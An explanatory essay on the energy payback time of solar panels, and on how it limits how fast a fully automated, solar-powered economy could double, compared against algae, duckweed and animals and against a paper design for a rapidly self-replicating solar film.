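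The fuel convention also distorts comparisons between countries. Fraunhofer's 2021 edition, summarised in pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), compared the same Chinese-made rooftop panel, rated at 19.9%, in different countries. Its payback time was 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada. India is only roughly 40% sunnier, which can't explain a threefold difference. Most of the rest probably comes from the grids. India burns a lot of coal in fairly inefficient power stations, so each unit of solar electricity counts as much more fuel there than in Canada, which gets most of its electricity from hydropower. For an industry that grows on its own electricity, only the difference in sunlight matters.

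### Recent payback times and the trend

The latest edition of *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the energy payback time at about one year, depending on location. The 2025 edition gives 1.1 years for European-made systems installed in northern Europe and 0.9 years for those installed in southern Europe. IEA PVPS results for European rooftop systems are also around a year.

Payback times were much longer twenty years ago. Fthenakis and Alsema (2006), in *Photovoltaics energy payback times, greenhouse gas emissions and external costs*, estimated 1.7 to 2.7 years for silicon systems in southern Europe. The longest time was for panels made from single-crystal silicon, the type that now dominates the market.

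The largest change since then has been in how much silicon panels use. Philipps and Warmuth report a fall from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024, thanks to thinner wafers, finer saws, larger crystals and more efficient cells. Purifying silicon and growing the crystal takes roughly 90 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram today. At that rate, 16 grams would take 1.44 kWh. A watt of panel at a good site generates about 1.4 kWh a year, so it would need about a year to repay the energy used to make 16 grams of silicon, but less than seven weeks for 2 grams.

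Thinner wafers would shorten the payback time by only a few more weeks, because the glass, frame and mounting would still take energy to make.

Thin-film panels require no silicon purification because manufacturers deposit a few micrometres of another semiconductor, usually cadmium telluride, directly on glass. Bhandari and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies published from 2000 to 2013 and adjusted their results to common assumptions. Average payback times ranged from 1.0 year for cadmium telluride to 4.1 years for single-crystal silicon, although the silicon figure is now far out of date. They found that embodied energy varied more between technologies than efficiency did, so it largely determined which had the shortest payback time. Cadmium telluride panels ranked first despite being less efficient than silicon ones.

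Louwen and colleagues (2016), in *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance after 40 years of photovoltaics development*, found that the energy needed to make silicon solar systems fell by 12 to 13% with each doubling of installed capacity. If that trend continued, halving today's payback time would take five more doublings, or 32 times as much solar capacity as the world has now. Payback time would fall much faster only if panel designs changed.

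### What should count as energy invested?

All the payback times above cover the panel, its mounting and its electrical equipment. They leave out storage, most of the grid and everything the workers consume. Critics who include some of these items find much lower energy returns.

Some studies report the energy return on investment, or EROI, which is a system's lifetime output divided by the energy invested in it. A system that lasts 25 years and recovers the invested energy in one year has an EROI of 25. In *Spain's Photovoltaic Revolution*, Prieto and Hall (2013) calculated an EROI of only about 2.5 for solar farms in Spain, counting the energy behind everything from access roads to insurance. Weißbach and colleagues (2013) calculated 3.9 for solar power in Germany, or 1.6 with enough storage to supply electricity on demand.

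Ferroni and Hopkirk (2016) went further and concluded that solar panels in Switzerland and Germany never repay their energy at all. They counted the following for each square metre, in kilowatt-hours of electricity:

| Item | Energy (kWh/m²) |
|---|---|
| Making and installing the system | 1,300 |
| Labour | 505 |
| Capital | 420 |
| Grid integration and storage | 349 |
| Faulty equipment | 90 |
| Total invested | 2,664 |
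| Output over 25 years | 2,203 |

These figures give an EROI of 0.83 and a payback time of about 30 years.

The wider boundary explains only part of this result. Without labour, capital, storage and faults, the total falls to 1,300 kWh, but the payback time is still nearly 15 years, more than ten times Fraunhofer's figure for northern Europe. That total equals 4,700 MJ/m², almost six times the rough budget above. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much energy it takes to make a panel and how much electricity the panel then produces.

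Raugei and colleagues (2017) replied that Ferroni and Hopkirk had used outdated data, counted some inputs twice and made poor assumptions about how panels perform. They also objected to comparing solar power on a wide boundary with nuclear power on a narrow one. For Switzerland, they calculated an EROI of roughly 7 to 10, depending on the boundary, or a payback time of about three years. Ferroni and Hopkirk defended their approach in a further reply, but few researchers have adopted their figures.

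The critics' question about boundaries is still reasonable, and the answer depends on the purpose. Ferroni and Hopkirk estimated the energy for labour and capital largely from their monetary cost. Most life-cycle studies leave out what workers consume because people eat and heat their homes whether or not they make solar panels. An automated industry would use robots and computers instead, and the energy to build and run them would count in full. The machines and buildings that capital pays for also use energy, although interest payments don't.

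If the factories ran at night, the energy needed to make storage would count as well. At a good site, a square metre of 22% panel delivers an average of 35 watts, so storing half of its daily output for the night would take about 420 watt-hours of battery. Estimates of the energy needed to make lithium-ion batteries vary widely. If it is 150 to 300 times what the battery can hold, the battery adds about 230 to 450 MJ per square metre. For a panel that took 1,000 MJ/m² to make, that lengthens a one-year payback time by roughly three to five months, before counting the energy lost in charging. The increase is substantial, but nowhere near enough to make solar power a net consumer of energy.

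### How fast solar capacity has grown

At 0.69 payback times per doubling, payback times of 0.9 to 1.1 years would allow solar capacity to double in 7.5 to 9 months.

World capacity has never doubled that fast over any long period.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–2015 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| 2014–2024 | 27% | 2.9 years |
| 2024 alone | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Limit set by energy payback | 150–200% | 0.6–0.8 years |

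The first row uses the growth rate from Louwen and colleagues, and the next two come from Philipps and Warmuth. The International Energy Agency estimates that world capacity rose from 1,555 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 2,157 a year later. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted 1,859 gigawatts at the end of 2024, so even total capacity is uncertain by about 15%.

The energy needed to make panels did not limit solar growth in 2024. Factories made about 703 gigawatts of panels that year, 100 gigawatts more than were installed, and prices kept falling. Buyers, grid connections and installers were in shorter supply than panels. A panel takes several times as long to earn back its cost as to generate the energy used to make it, because most of the cost is labour and equipment.

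At a payback time of one year, making the 602 gigawatts of panels installed in 2024 took about as much energy as they generate in a year, roughly 750 terawatt-hours. That was about a third of what all the world's panels generated in 2024. Little of the energy used to make them came directly from solar panels. About 80% of the year's panels came from China, where coal still generates more than half of the electricity.

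The industry's energy balance was much worse in the 2000s, when capacity often grew by half or more in a year. At 50% annual growth, an industry with a payback time of 2.5 years uses all of its panels' output to expand, and if it grows faster, it uses more energy than its panels produce. Dale and Benson (2013) found that solar power had probably just become a net energy producer and expected that before 2020 it would repay the energy used for its early growth. Louwen and colleagues placed full repayment between 1997 and 2018, depending on how well older panels had performed. Both studies suggest that the industry has now repaid that energy.

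### An automated economy powered by today's panels

Life-cycle studies trace the materials in one product, so they always have to cut off the supply chain somewhere. Another approach uses national accounts, such as the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) combines tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each one needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, also discusses this approach in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

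He uses the tables to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced and had the best mix of industries for growth. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate. He assumes that robots and computers replace all human workers, at a cost of $30,000 per robot body, while production methods stay the same. He also assumes that factories run around the clock, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance. On those assumptions, the US economy could grow at 0.79 a year, doubling in 10.5 months.

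That version still includes offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* (2026), Binder removes the equipment and services needed only for human workers. Without construction delays, this raises the maximum growth rate to 1.15 a year with the present energy mix. If the whole economy runs on electricity from today's utility-scale solar panels instead of fossil fuels, the rate falls to 0.48.

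The same tables give a payback time for each industry, which is how long it must run to produce as much of its own product as its expansion requires. For electricity, the requirement includes the power used by every supplier and by the suppliers' suppliers.

| Industry | Payback, present energy mix | Payback, all electric with solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
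| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Whole economy: growth per year** | **1.15** | **0.48** |
| **Whole economy: doubling time** | **7 months** | **17 months** |

The payback time for electricity rises nineteenfold, to 1.6 years, for two reasons. First, a gas-fired power station takes little energy to build for the power it delivers, and most of the energy it uses is fuel burned as it runs. A solar farm needs no fuel, but almost all the energy it requires is used before it delivers any, so a fast-growing economy has to supply that energy from a smaller stock of panels. Second, the furnaces, trucks and mines that now burn fuel directly would run on electricity, so the energy they need to build a solar farm would also count towards the electricity industry's payback time.

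If electricity were the only limit, an energy payback time of 1.6 years would hold growth to a rate of 0.64 per year, which doubles the economy in 13 months. Building everything else the economy needs lengthens the doubling time to 17 months.

Energy limits growth much less with the present energy mix. Oil and gas have the longest payback time in that mix, but 41 days is far too short to explain a doubling time of about seven months, which results from many industries needing one another's products. Making energy entirely free would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time to about five and a half months. Energy becomes the tightest limit by a wide margin only when solar panels replace fossil fuels.

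Fossil fuels could not support the faster rate for long. Binder estimates that building enough factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. At maximum growth, those two doublings would take little more than a year. There is enough coal for many more doublings, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate.

The payback time of 1.6 years is about 50% longer than the figure from life-cycle studies. Some increase is expected because the tables include design, construction, business services and other purchases that a list of materials leaves out. But even with these purchases included, the payback time is far shorter than Ferroni and Hopkirk's 30 years, which is good evidence that their result comes from something other than the breadth of their accounting.

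Binder's figure also has weaknesses. It infers energy use from spending, and solar farms in the United States are expensive by world standards, partly because of tariffs and high installation costs. These higher prices inflate the estimate of the energy used to make each panel, so the true payback time could be shorter. But Binder also assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel, which makes the payback time look too short. That ratio is about right for engines but too high for furnaces, and making steel, glass and silicon takes a great deal of heat.

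Running the economy at night would also slow growth. An earlier version of the model, which still included offices and driver's cabs, used projected costs for 2030. In that version, solar power with four hours of battery storage allowed growth of 0.45 a year, a doubling in 18 months, while nuclear power allowed 0.50. A reader of the series objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

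Construction time also slows growth. With the present energy mix, the fastest building times Binder considers realistic reduce the growth rate from 1.15 to 0.88 a year, lengthening the doubling time from about seven months to nine and a half. The same delays would reduce the growth rate of a slower-growing solar economy by a smaller proportion.

The 17-month figure also depends on the economy already having the right mix of industries. The United States has far too many shops and offices and far too few steelworks and machine builders, and Binder estimates that changing the mix would take several years. The calculation uses today's heavy, long-lived panels. Redesigning them as thin plastic films meant to last a year could eliminate most of the energy needed to make them.

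## Arguments from biological growth to industrial growth

Some writers on AI and economic growth expect an automated industry to double in far less than the 17 months that today's solar panels would allow. As evidence, they cite algae, duckweed, fruit flies and rats, which multiply in hours, days or weeks. But flies and rats get their energy from food, so only the algae and duckweed are evidence about how fast something can double when it has to collect its own sunlight.

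### Algae as support for a trend

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on AI, made a version of the argument in 2020 that started from solar panels. Their energy payback time had been falling as the industry grew. He projected that it could reach a few months once solar power met a large fraction of world energy demand, and weeks or even days if panels covered much of the planet. He cited algae, which can reproduce in as little as eight hours under ideal conditions, as some support for the most extreme values.

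This is an extrapolation. The algae show that its end point is physically possible, but they can't show whether panels will follow the trend that far. Eight hours is a modest figure, since the fastest cells double in about two hours in the laboratory.

The record so far suggests that the energy payback time of solar panels will fall to weeks rather than days. The world's panels now generate about a quarter of a terawatt on average, and raising that to 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet would take about 15 doublings. If each doubling cut embodied energy by the 12 to 13% that Louwen and colleagues found, a one-year payback time would fall to about seven weeks. To reach three days, each doubling would have to cut it by about 27%. Panel prices have fallen that fast, but the energy used to make panels has fallen more slowly.

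Shulman has since discussed growth in two long interviews. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, he described a feedback loop in AI research in which better computers design still better ones. He added that any other input the loop needs eventually becomes a bottleneck. Energy is an obvious candidate for that bottleneck in factories that copy themselves.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman used biology to estimate how large a machine economy could become. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a whole body on 100, so machines that efficient must be possible. Harvesting 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 artificial brains or 10,000 human-sized robots for each person. This estimate doesn't limit how quickly the economy could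 reach that size. In its introduction, 80,000 Hours argues that because some complex organisms replicate in days, a machine economy that copied itself every few months "could be a conservative estimate". Whether it is conservative depends on the organism used for comparison, because animals that double in days rely on food that other organisms have grown.

### Flies and rats as a speed limit

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar rely more heavily on animals in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could build more robots. They estimate that the first doubling would take about a year with present technology. Their calculations include comparing the value of factories' equipment with what the factories produce in a year, and working out how soon a $100,000 humanoid robot, working day and night, would earn back its cost. They expect doublings to speed up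 as robot makers gain experience, and they use biology to estimate when this speedup would stop.

Davidson and Hadshar look at the fastest-growing animals with brains rather than at bacteria, because a bacterium may be too simple to build complex machines. A fruit fly kept at 29 °C becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about every 1.2 days. Rats are stronger and more capable, and their populations can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could double.

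This is an argument by analogy from two animals. Flies prove that a body with a brain can copy itself in days, but not that anything able to rebuild an industrial economy can do so. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that flies are weak, have limited minds and can't follow arbitrary instructions.

The two animals matter because nothing else in the argument sets a lower limit on the doubling time. Companies have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and Davidson and Hadshar calculate that sunlight could support 100 trillion, a billion times as many. If the doubling time falls tenfold each time production grows by a factor of 100,000, it will be a few days by the time there are 100 trillion robots. If it falls tenfold with each thousandfold increase, it will be a few hours. Their most aggressive assumption, a tenfold fall with each tenfold increase, gives less than a second.

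This calculation uses energy only to limit the number of robots, at 100 watts each, but energy should also limit how fast they multiply. Suppose a robot weighs 70 kilograms and its parts take 100 MJ/kg to make, the same as a solar panel. At 100 watts, it would need more than two years to collect the energy for one copy of itself. For the robots to double every six days, each would need more than 9,000 watts, and the same sunlight could then support only about a hundredth as many of them. The number of panels supplying that power would also have to double every six days.

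In the discussion under *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader asked why anyone should expect evolution to have found the fastest possible doubling time. A co-author conceded that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Engineers might design something that doubles faster than flies and can still rebuild an economy. The real limit could also be slower, if such a machine needs abilities that flies lack. The co-author also pointed out that people now consume about 80% of economic output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, doublings would take five times as long as calculated in the note.

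### The payback objection

Another reader argued that the note had ignored a hard limit. A factory that runs on sunlight can't copy itself until its panels have collected enough energy to make the copy's panels. The reader cited energy payback times of one to four years for solar panels and about half a year for a wind turbine in Brazil. Aluminium smelters and chip factories can't tolerate long shutdowns, so they would also need energy storage, which would add to the payback time. The reader expected each copy to take years.

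The argument relies on the same principle as the doubling-time relation, but its numbers are too pessimistic. The four-year figure comes from studies of silicon panels published by 2013, and current panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. If all that energy went into making more panels, growth would compound and the stock would double in 0.69 payback times, or about eight months.

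A third participant replied that no law of physics sets the payback time at a year, and gave duckweed as an example of a plant that doubles in a day or two. Duckweed is much better evidence than flies or rats, because it builds its own solar collectors with the energy they gather. The fastest clone in Ziegler and colleagues' laboratory comparison doubled in 1.34 days. At a good site, a mat of duckweed that is 3% efficient and weighs up to 50 grams per square metre could double that fast on ordinary sunlight. Growers supply its fertiliser, but if the plant also had to provide the roughly 3 MJ used to produce the fertiliser in each kilogram of duckweed, its doubling time would rise by only about 15%.

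The reader who had raised the objection mostly agreed, and turned to how far the payback time could fall. Solar cells are already fairly close to their maximum efficiency, so most of the reduction would have to come from lowering the embodied energy of panels. The reader expected embodied energy to stop falling once panels became too fragile to survive a windstorm. Duckweed largely avoids this problem because it floats, and it can replace damaged fronds within days. A panel on open ground needs some mass to hold it in place and protect it, and the duckweed example doesn't show how much.

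The same reader considered using living things directly. An organism with better photosynthesis than any plant seemed feasible, since plants convert at most about 5% of sunlight into chemical energy, but controlling it seemed harder. If the organism spends energy on molecules that its owner wants, mutants that stop making them will grow faster and take over. If engineers prevent it from evolving, viruses, parasites and predators will still adapt to it. Pests already cause similar trouble in the Arizona algae ponds.

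### Animals live on stored sunlight

Lorentz manifold, a user of the forum LessWrong, explained why animals are poor guides to industrial growth. An animal's food already contains amino acids and other finished parts, so the animal uses only about 1 MJ to build each kilogram of new tissue. Machines would have the same advantage only if usable components from an earlier civilisation were lying around everywhere.

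A laboratory rat eats about 20 grams of dry feed a day, which contains 0.34 MJ. An Iowa maize field produces about 17 MJ of grain per square metre a year, so each rat needs about 7 square metres of maize. The rats' six-week doubling time does not account for the field or the months the maize took to grow.

An animal and its food supply can't keep doubling faster than the food supply could alone. Suppose algae can double every day, and the flies that eat them turn a fifth of what they eat into new flies. If both double every two days, the flies can eat half of the algae's new growth, and will weigh a fifth as much as the algae. If the flies eat a larger share, both grow more slowly. Even flies that could double in an hour would eventually have to slow to the algae's growth rate.

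For a while, animals can escape this limit by eating biomass that plants stored earlier. In the discussion, a reader suggested feeding a thousand specially designed flies in this way, starting with a gram in total and doubling every two days. After 100 days they would weigh a trillion kilograms, as much as ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each. Something like metamorphosis would then merge the flies into large bodies. One of the note's authors doubted this step, because metamorphosis changes one animal rather than combining millions, and because larger and more sophisticated organisms generally take longer to reproduce.

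The flies would also need enough food. If fresh fly tissue holds about 7 MJ/kg and the flies again convert a fifth of their food into tissue, they would eat about 2 billion tonnes of dry food in the 100 days. That is less than the world's yearly cereal harvest, but they would eat half of their total in the last two days. If they kept doubling, after another 18 days they would have eaten a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry mass of everything alive on Earth. From then on, they could grow only as fast as plants and algae captured new sunlight. An industry that grows on oil also depends on a limited store of energy, though a larger one.

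### Materials from air, water and rock

Duckweed and algae collect their own energy, so the food-chain objection doesn't apply to them. lorentz manifold objected to using them as a guide to industrial growth for a different reason. These organisms take carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts from their surroundings, and their proteins can pick out the elements they need using little energy. Industry has to dig up rock, crush or melt it, and separate a small useful fraction from the rest.

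The same commenter estimated industry's doubling time from two quantities. One is the energy needed to make a kilogram of equipment, and the other is the power that a kilogram of equipment handles. Dividing the first by the second gives a payback time, so

doubling time = 0.69 × energy per kilogram ÷ power per kilogram

At 100 MJ/kg and 1 to 10 W/kg, the doubling time is between 80 days and 2.2 years. The commenter summarizes this as several months to a year, which corresponds to the upper half of the power range.

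| | Alga | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Power per kilogram | 160 W | 3.2 W |
| Energy per kilogram | 20 MJ | 100 MJ |
| Doubling time | 1 day | about 250 days |

Raw materials mainly affect the energy needed per kilogram (second row), which is five times higher for the panel than for the alga. The rest of the panel's disadvantage comes from the first row, because it uses 50 times as much mass as an alga to collect each watt. Even if panel materials took no more energy per kilogram than algae do, the panel would still need about 50 days to double.

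Chemistry doesn't fix even the factor of five. The commenter attributed the 100 MJ/kg largely to the strength of chemical bonds in rock, but Binder's figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026) suggest that bonds account for much less. The thermodynamic minimum for making steel from ore is about 7 MJ/kg, and current processes use about 13. For aluminium, the figures are about 29 and 76. A kilogram of dry algae contains 20 MJ, all of which the cell had to store. In principle, then, making a kilogram of steel takes about a third as much energy as making a kilogram of algae, and a kilogram of aluminium takes about one and a half times as much.

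Scarcer elements take more energy to produce because their ores are dilute. Miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and crushing the rock takes far more energy than the chemical processing. Binder also notes that the best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy and have barely improved in decades. A designer can therefore save more energy by using less material, or a different one, than by waiting for better smelters.

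Binder gives about 28 MJ/kg as the energy needed to make common plastics, but this assumes they are made from oil or gas, which already contains most of the energy in the finished plastic. Making polyethylene from carbon dioxide and water, as an alga makes its tissue, would take at least the 46 MJ/kg or so that it releases when it burns.

Another reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a new mine typically needs more than a decade of exploration and study, nearly two years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. A co-author replied that the robots could still double every year despite a three-year wait, building eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before.

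Starting mines three years ahead works if the economy doubles every year and mines are a small part of it, because each set of mines has to supply an economy eight times the size of the one that starts building it. It can't work for the doubling times of days or weeks that flies and rats are cited to support. If the economy doubled every month, a mine begun three years ahead would have to be sized for an economy about 70 billion times larger. Mines would have to open within weeks, which may be possible for robots working around the clock on known deposits. Algae have no such delay, because the water brings nutrients to the cell.

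### What algae cannot do

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder treats algae as proof that self-replication can be much faster than in any industrial system, but rejects them as a model for industry because they can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or carry energy over long distances. Binder concludes that nothing like them could power a real economy.

The first claim is slightly too strong. In 2022, researchers at Cambridge ran a small computer chip for more than six months on the current from cyanobacteria in a container about the size of an AA battery. An economy could also burn algae in a power station. The one-day alga in the earlier example stores 6 watts per square metre, and a power station would turn about a third of that into electricity. That leaves 2 watts, a sixteenth of what a panel delivers, before subtracting the energy needed to collect and dry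 the cells. Burned algae also can't contribute to growth, so a culture takes twice as long to double if half of its new biomass is harvested.

Binder's other two points are stronger. Trees are an example of photosynthetic organisms that do build large structures and move energy around inside them. A mature temperate forest might hold 30 kilograms of dry matter per square metre and add 1.2 kilograms a year. Even if all of that growth became new forest as productive as the old, the forest would take about 17 years to double. Trees can copy themselves faster than this, because much of the wood is dead support tissue and young trees grow proportionally faster. But a tree has to build its trunk from the same energy supply it uses to grow new leaves.

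Binder doesn't extend the argument to every conceivable technology. Advanced nanotechnology might combine the speed of cells with the abilities of machines, though it would still need materials to store electricity overnight and carry it across a country. He thinks such a system would double in weeks. If it could do all its work where it collected its energy, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

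### Does higher efficiency mean faster doubling?

One could extend these arguments to suggest that solar-powered machines might double several times faster than algae, since algae can double in a day while storing 3% of the sunlight they receive, and panels convert 20%. Shulman mentions both the high efficiency of panels and the fast growth of algae, but doesn't draw this inference.

The doubling-time relation shows when the step is valid. Dividing the alga's doubling time by the machine's gives

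machine's speed relative to the alga = (machine's efficiency ÷ alga's efficiency) × (alga's invested energy ÷ machine's invested energy)

where the invested energy is per square metre. The second fraction equals one only when both have the same energy invested in each square metre, and only then is the machine faster by the full ratio of their efficiencies. That ratio is 6.7 for 20% and 3%, or 5.3 after the panel's outdoor losses reduce its 20% to 16%.

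| Energy invested (MJ/m²) | Doubling time at 3% | Doubling time at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 day | 4.5 hours |
| 4 | 5.3 days | 1 day |
| 100 | 134 days | 25 days |
| 1,010 | 3.7 years | 253 days |

In every row, the more efficient collector doubles 5.3 times as fast. But the alga that doubles in one day belongs in the first row and today's solar panel belongs in the last, so the panel takes about 250 times as long to double even though it is more efficient.

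The inference is roughly right for the forest. At 20 MJ/kg, the forest's 30 kilograms per square metre hold 600 MJ, fairly close to the panel's 1,010 MJ. In a year, the panel delivers about 42 times as much energy as the forest stores, and it doubles about 25 times as fast. The inference would also be roughly right for an engineered alga with better photosynthesis and an otherwise unchanged body, at least until its ribosomes or enzymes, rather than its energy supply, limited its growth.

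The efficiency ratio also depends on how energy is counted. If the alga burns 30% of what it captures, counting that respiration as invested energy raises its efficiency from 3% to 4.3% and lowers the panel's advantage from 5.3 to 3.7, without changing either doubling time.

Small size doesn't guarantee fast doubling either. Davidson and Hadshar expect ever smaller machines to replicate faster, partly because small objects have more surface area per unit of mass. In reply, lorentz manifold argued that small machines lose this advantage when they pile up, and that the shape of the whole system matters more than the size of its units. The reply is correct for a system that runs on sunlight. Microscopic algae at a density of one kilogram per square metre would take about 27 days to double at 3% efficiency, even if each cell could divide in two hours with enough light. A large machine spread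 out as a thin sheet could double faster.

An alga's 37 grams per square metre include the ribosomes and enzymes that build the next cell, but a solar panel needs separate mines, smelters and factories to use its electricity. According to lorentz manifold, that equipment takes about as much energy to build as the power system that supplies it, so the industry would double in about twice the time the panels alone would need. The 4 MJ per square metre that allows a one-day doubling at 16% efficiency therefore has to cover the panel and its share of the wiring, batteries, factories and robots. At 28 MJ/kg, that is the energy in about 140 grams of plastic.

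## Engineering estimates of a solar power system built to copy itself

Damon Binder has designed, on paper, a solar film that takes about 4.1 MJ of energy per square metre to make, close to what a collector would need to double in a day. An economy powered by the film would also need cables, batteries and factories. Counting those, Binder estimates that the power system's shortest doubling time is about 16 days. The comparable limit for today's panels is about 13 months.

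### A film in place of a panel

Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for decades. If the number of panels doubles every few weeks or months, nearly all of them are new, and each one only has to last long enough to supply the energy to build its successors. Binder therefore designed panels to last one year.

The result resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over soil to keep down weeds. A machine unrolls it across the ground and pins it with steel staples. The plastic encloses two layers of perovskite stacked as a tandem cell, the upper one for visible light and the lower one for near-infrared. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, which is enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use.

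| Part of the film | Mass (g/m²) | Energy (MJ/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Three plastic sheets | 67.8 | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6.0 | 1.20 |
| Perovskite absorbers | 4.8 | 0.29 |
| Steel staples | 11.0 | 0.14 |
| Electrodes and other coatings | 9.9 | 0.23 |
| Forming and laminating the film | – | 0.32 |
| Total | 99.5 | 4.08 |

The perovskite takes only 7% of the energy, and most of the rest goes into protecting it. The moisture barriers weigh very little, but depositing them takes about 200 MJ per kilogram.

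Binder assumes that the film is 25% efficient and loses a fifth of its output to dust, heat and wiring. With an average of 200 W/m² of sunlight it delivers 40 W/m², or 3.46 MJ a day:

4.08 ÷ 3.46 = 1.2 days

If nothing but the film were needed, a stock of it could double in about 20 hours. An ordinary panel takes about 250 times as much energy to make per square metre, mostly because it weighs about 100 times as much. Per kilogram, the panel takes only two and a half times as much energy as the film.

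### Cables, batteries and a thousand kilometres of line

Binder puts a converter in the middle of each hectare of film. Copper cables carry current to the converter at 1,500 volts, and the converter raises the voltage for transmission to the user. The cables add 0.5 MJ per square metre of film and the converter adds 1.4 MJ, mostly for its copper windings. Together they raise the payback time to 1.7 days.

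Supplying power at night is harder, because a lithium-ion battery takes far more energy to make than it can hold. Binder proposes storing energy in iron ore, which takes almost no energy to obtain. Charging an iron-air battery turns the ore into metal, and discharging it lets the metal rust. He estimates that such a battery takes 3.8 MJ to make for each megajoule it delivers per cycle. More than a third of that is used to reduce the ore the first time, since ordinary cycling never fully returns the iron to its original state.

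An iron-air battery returns about 55% of the electricity put into it, so the system needs about a third more film to cover the loss. With storage, the payback time is 4.3 days.

The last component is 1,000 kilometres of transmission line, with bare aluminium conductors on steel towers at ±500,000 volts.

| System | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|
| Film alone | 1.2 |
| With cables and converters | 1.7 |
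| With storage | 4.3 |
| With storage and 1,000 km of line | 10.4 |

The film accounts for only 17% of the energy needed to build the complete system, while the line, cables and converters account for nearly two thirds. Halving the energy needed to make the film would shorten the payback time by less than a day, whereas moving the factories next to the solar field would shorten it by six days.

Without batteries, the long-distance system has a longer payback time, 12.3 days. A line connected directly to the film carries no current at night and a large current at noon. Resistive losses grow with the square of the current, so for the same average power and loss, this line needs about 2.5 times (π²/4) as much conductor as one supplied steadily from batteries. The break-even length, beyond which the aluminium saved outweighs the added batteries, is between 500 and 1,000 kilometres.

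All these figures are based on the energy that industry now uses for each material. At the thermodynamic minimum, which no factory will reach, the payback time of the complete system would be 3.4 days.

### Energy committed before the first watt

An energy payback time of 10.4 days would allow the fleet to double every 7.2 days if all the energy needed to make new film could be used at the moment the film began to work. Some of that energy has to be used earlier, when the fleet is smaller, so doubling takes longer. The correction is the same as for a lag between investment and output, except that each step in the supply chain has its own lag.

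Binder assumes that robots move material straight from one step to the next, so only physical processing takes time. Aluminium spends about a day in the smelter, and cast steel needs 18 hours to cool. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, because a faster current would make the metal grow in spikes, but little of the system's energy passes through that step. A solar field finished at sunset produces no power until morning. The average lag, weighted by energy, is 2.4 days, which lengthens the doubling time from 7.2 days to 8.7.

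Real supply chains also have queues, warehouses and trucks. Even a few days of waiting at each link would outweigh all the processing time.

### Energy to build the factories

The second correction matters more. One example is the cell used to smelt aluminium, a steel shell lined with brick and carbon and filled with molten salt. Binder's version takes about 2.6 terajoules (TJ, a million megajoules) to build and produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which has an embodied energy of 62 TJ. The energy passing through the cell therefore equals the energy that built it after about 16 days, which Binder calls the cell's breakeven time.

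If the cell ran for 20 years, the energy that built it would add about 0.2% to the energy in each tonne of aluminium. But in an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average cell is less than three weeks old and has made very little. At a growth rate of λ per day, counting the factory multiplies the energy in its product by

1 + λ × breakeven time

Adding this up over 36 manufacturing and construction processes gives

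payback time = 10.4 + 154λ

The 154 comes from multiplying each process's share of the payback time by its own breakeven time.

| Process | Direct share of payback (days) | Breakeven time (days) | Product (days²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making silicon power devices | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
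| Everything else | 6.56 | – | 54 |
| Total | 10.4 | – | 154 |

(The products come from unrounded figures.) Silicon devices need hardly any energy directly, but the plant that makes them is so elaborate that they rank third.

The fastest possible growth is the rate at which λ times the payback time equals one:

1 = 10.4λ + 154λ²

λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) ÷ (2 × 154) = 0.0536 per day

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ 0.0536 = 12.9 days

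At this rate the energy payback time is 18.7 days, of which 8.3 days are needed to recover the energy used to build the factories. Faster growth lowers the average age of the factories, which raises the energy required for everything they produce and so limits growth.

Binder also allows two to three weeks to build most factories, and up to five weeks for smelters and kilns, because their brick linings crack if they heat up too quickly. With these delays and the supply-chain lags included, the estimate is 16 days.

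| Design | Payback without factories (days) | Doubling time without delays (days) | Doubling time with delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local use, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Local use, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Using the power locally and only in daylight cuts the payback time by a factor of six, but the doubling time by only about half. Factories that stand idle at night have to be larger to make the same amount, so part of the energy saved on batteries goes into building them.

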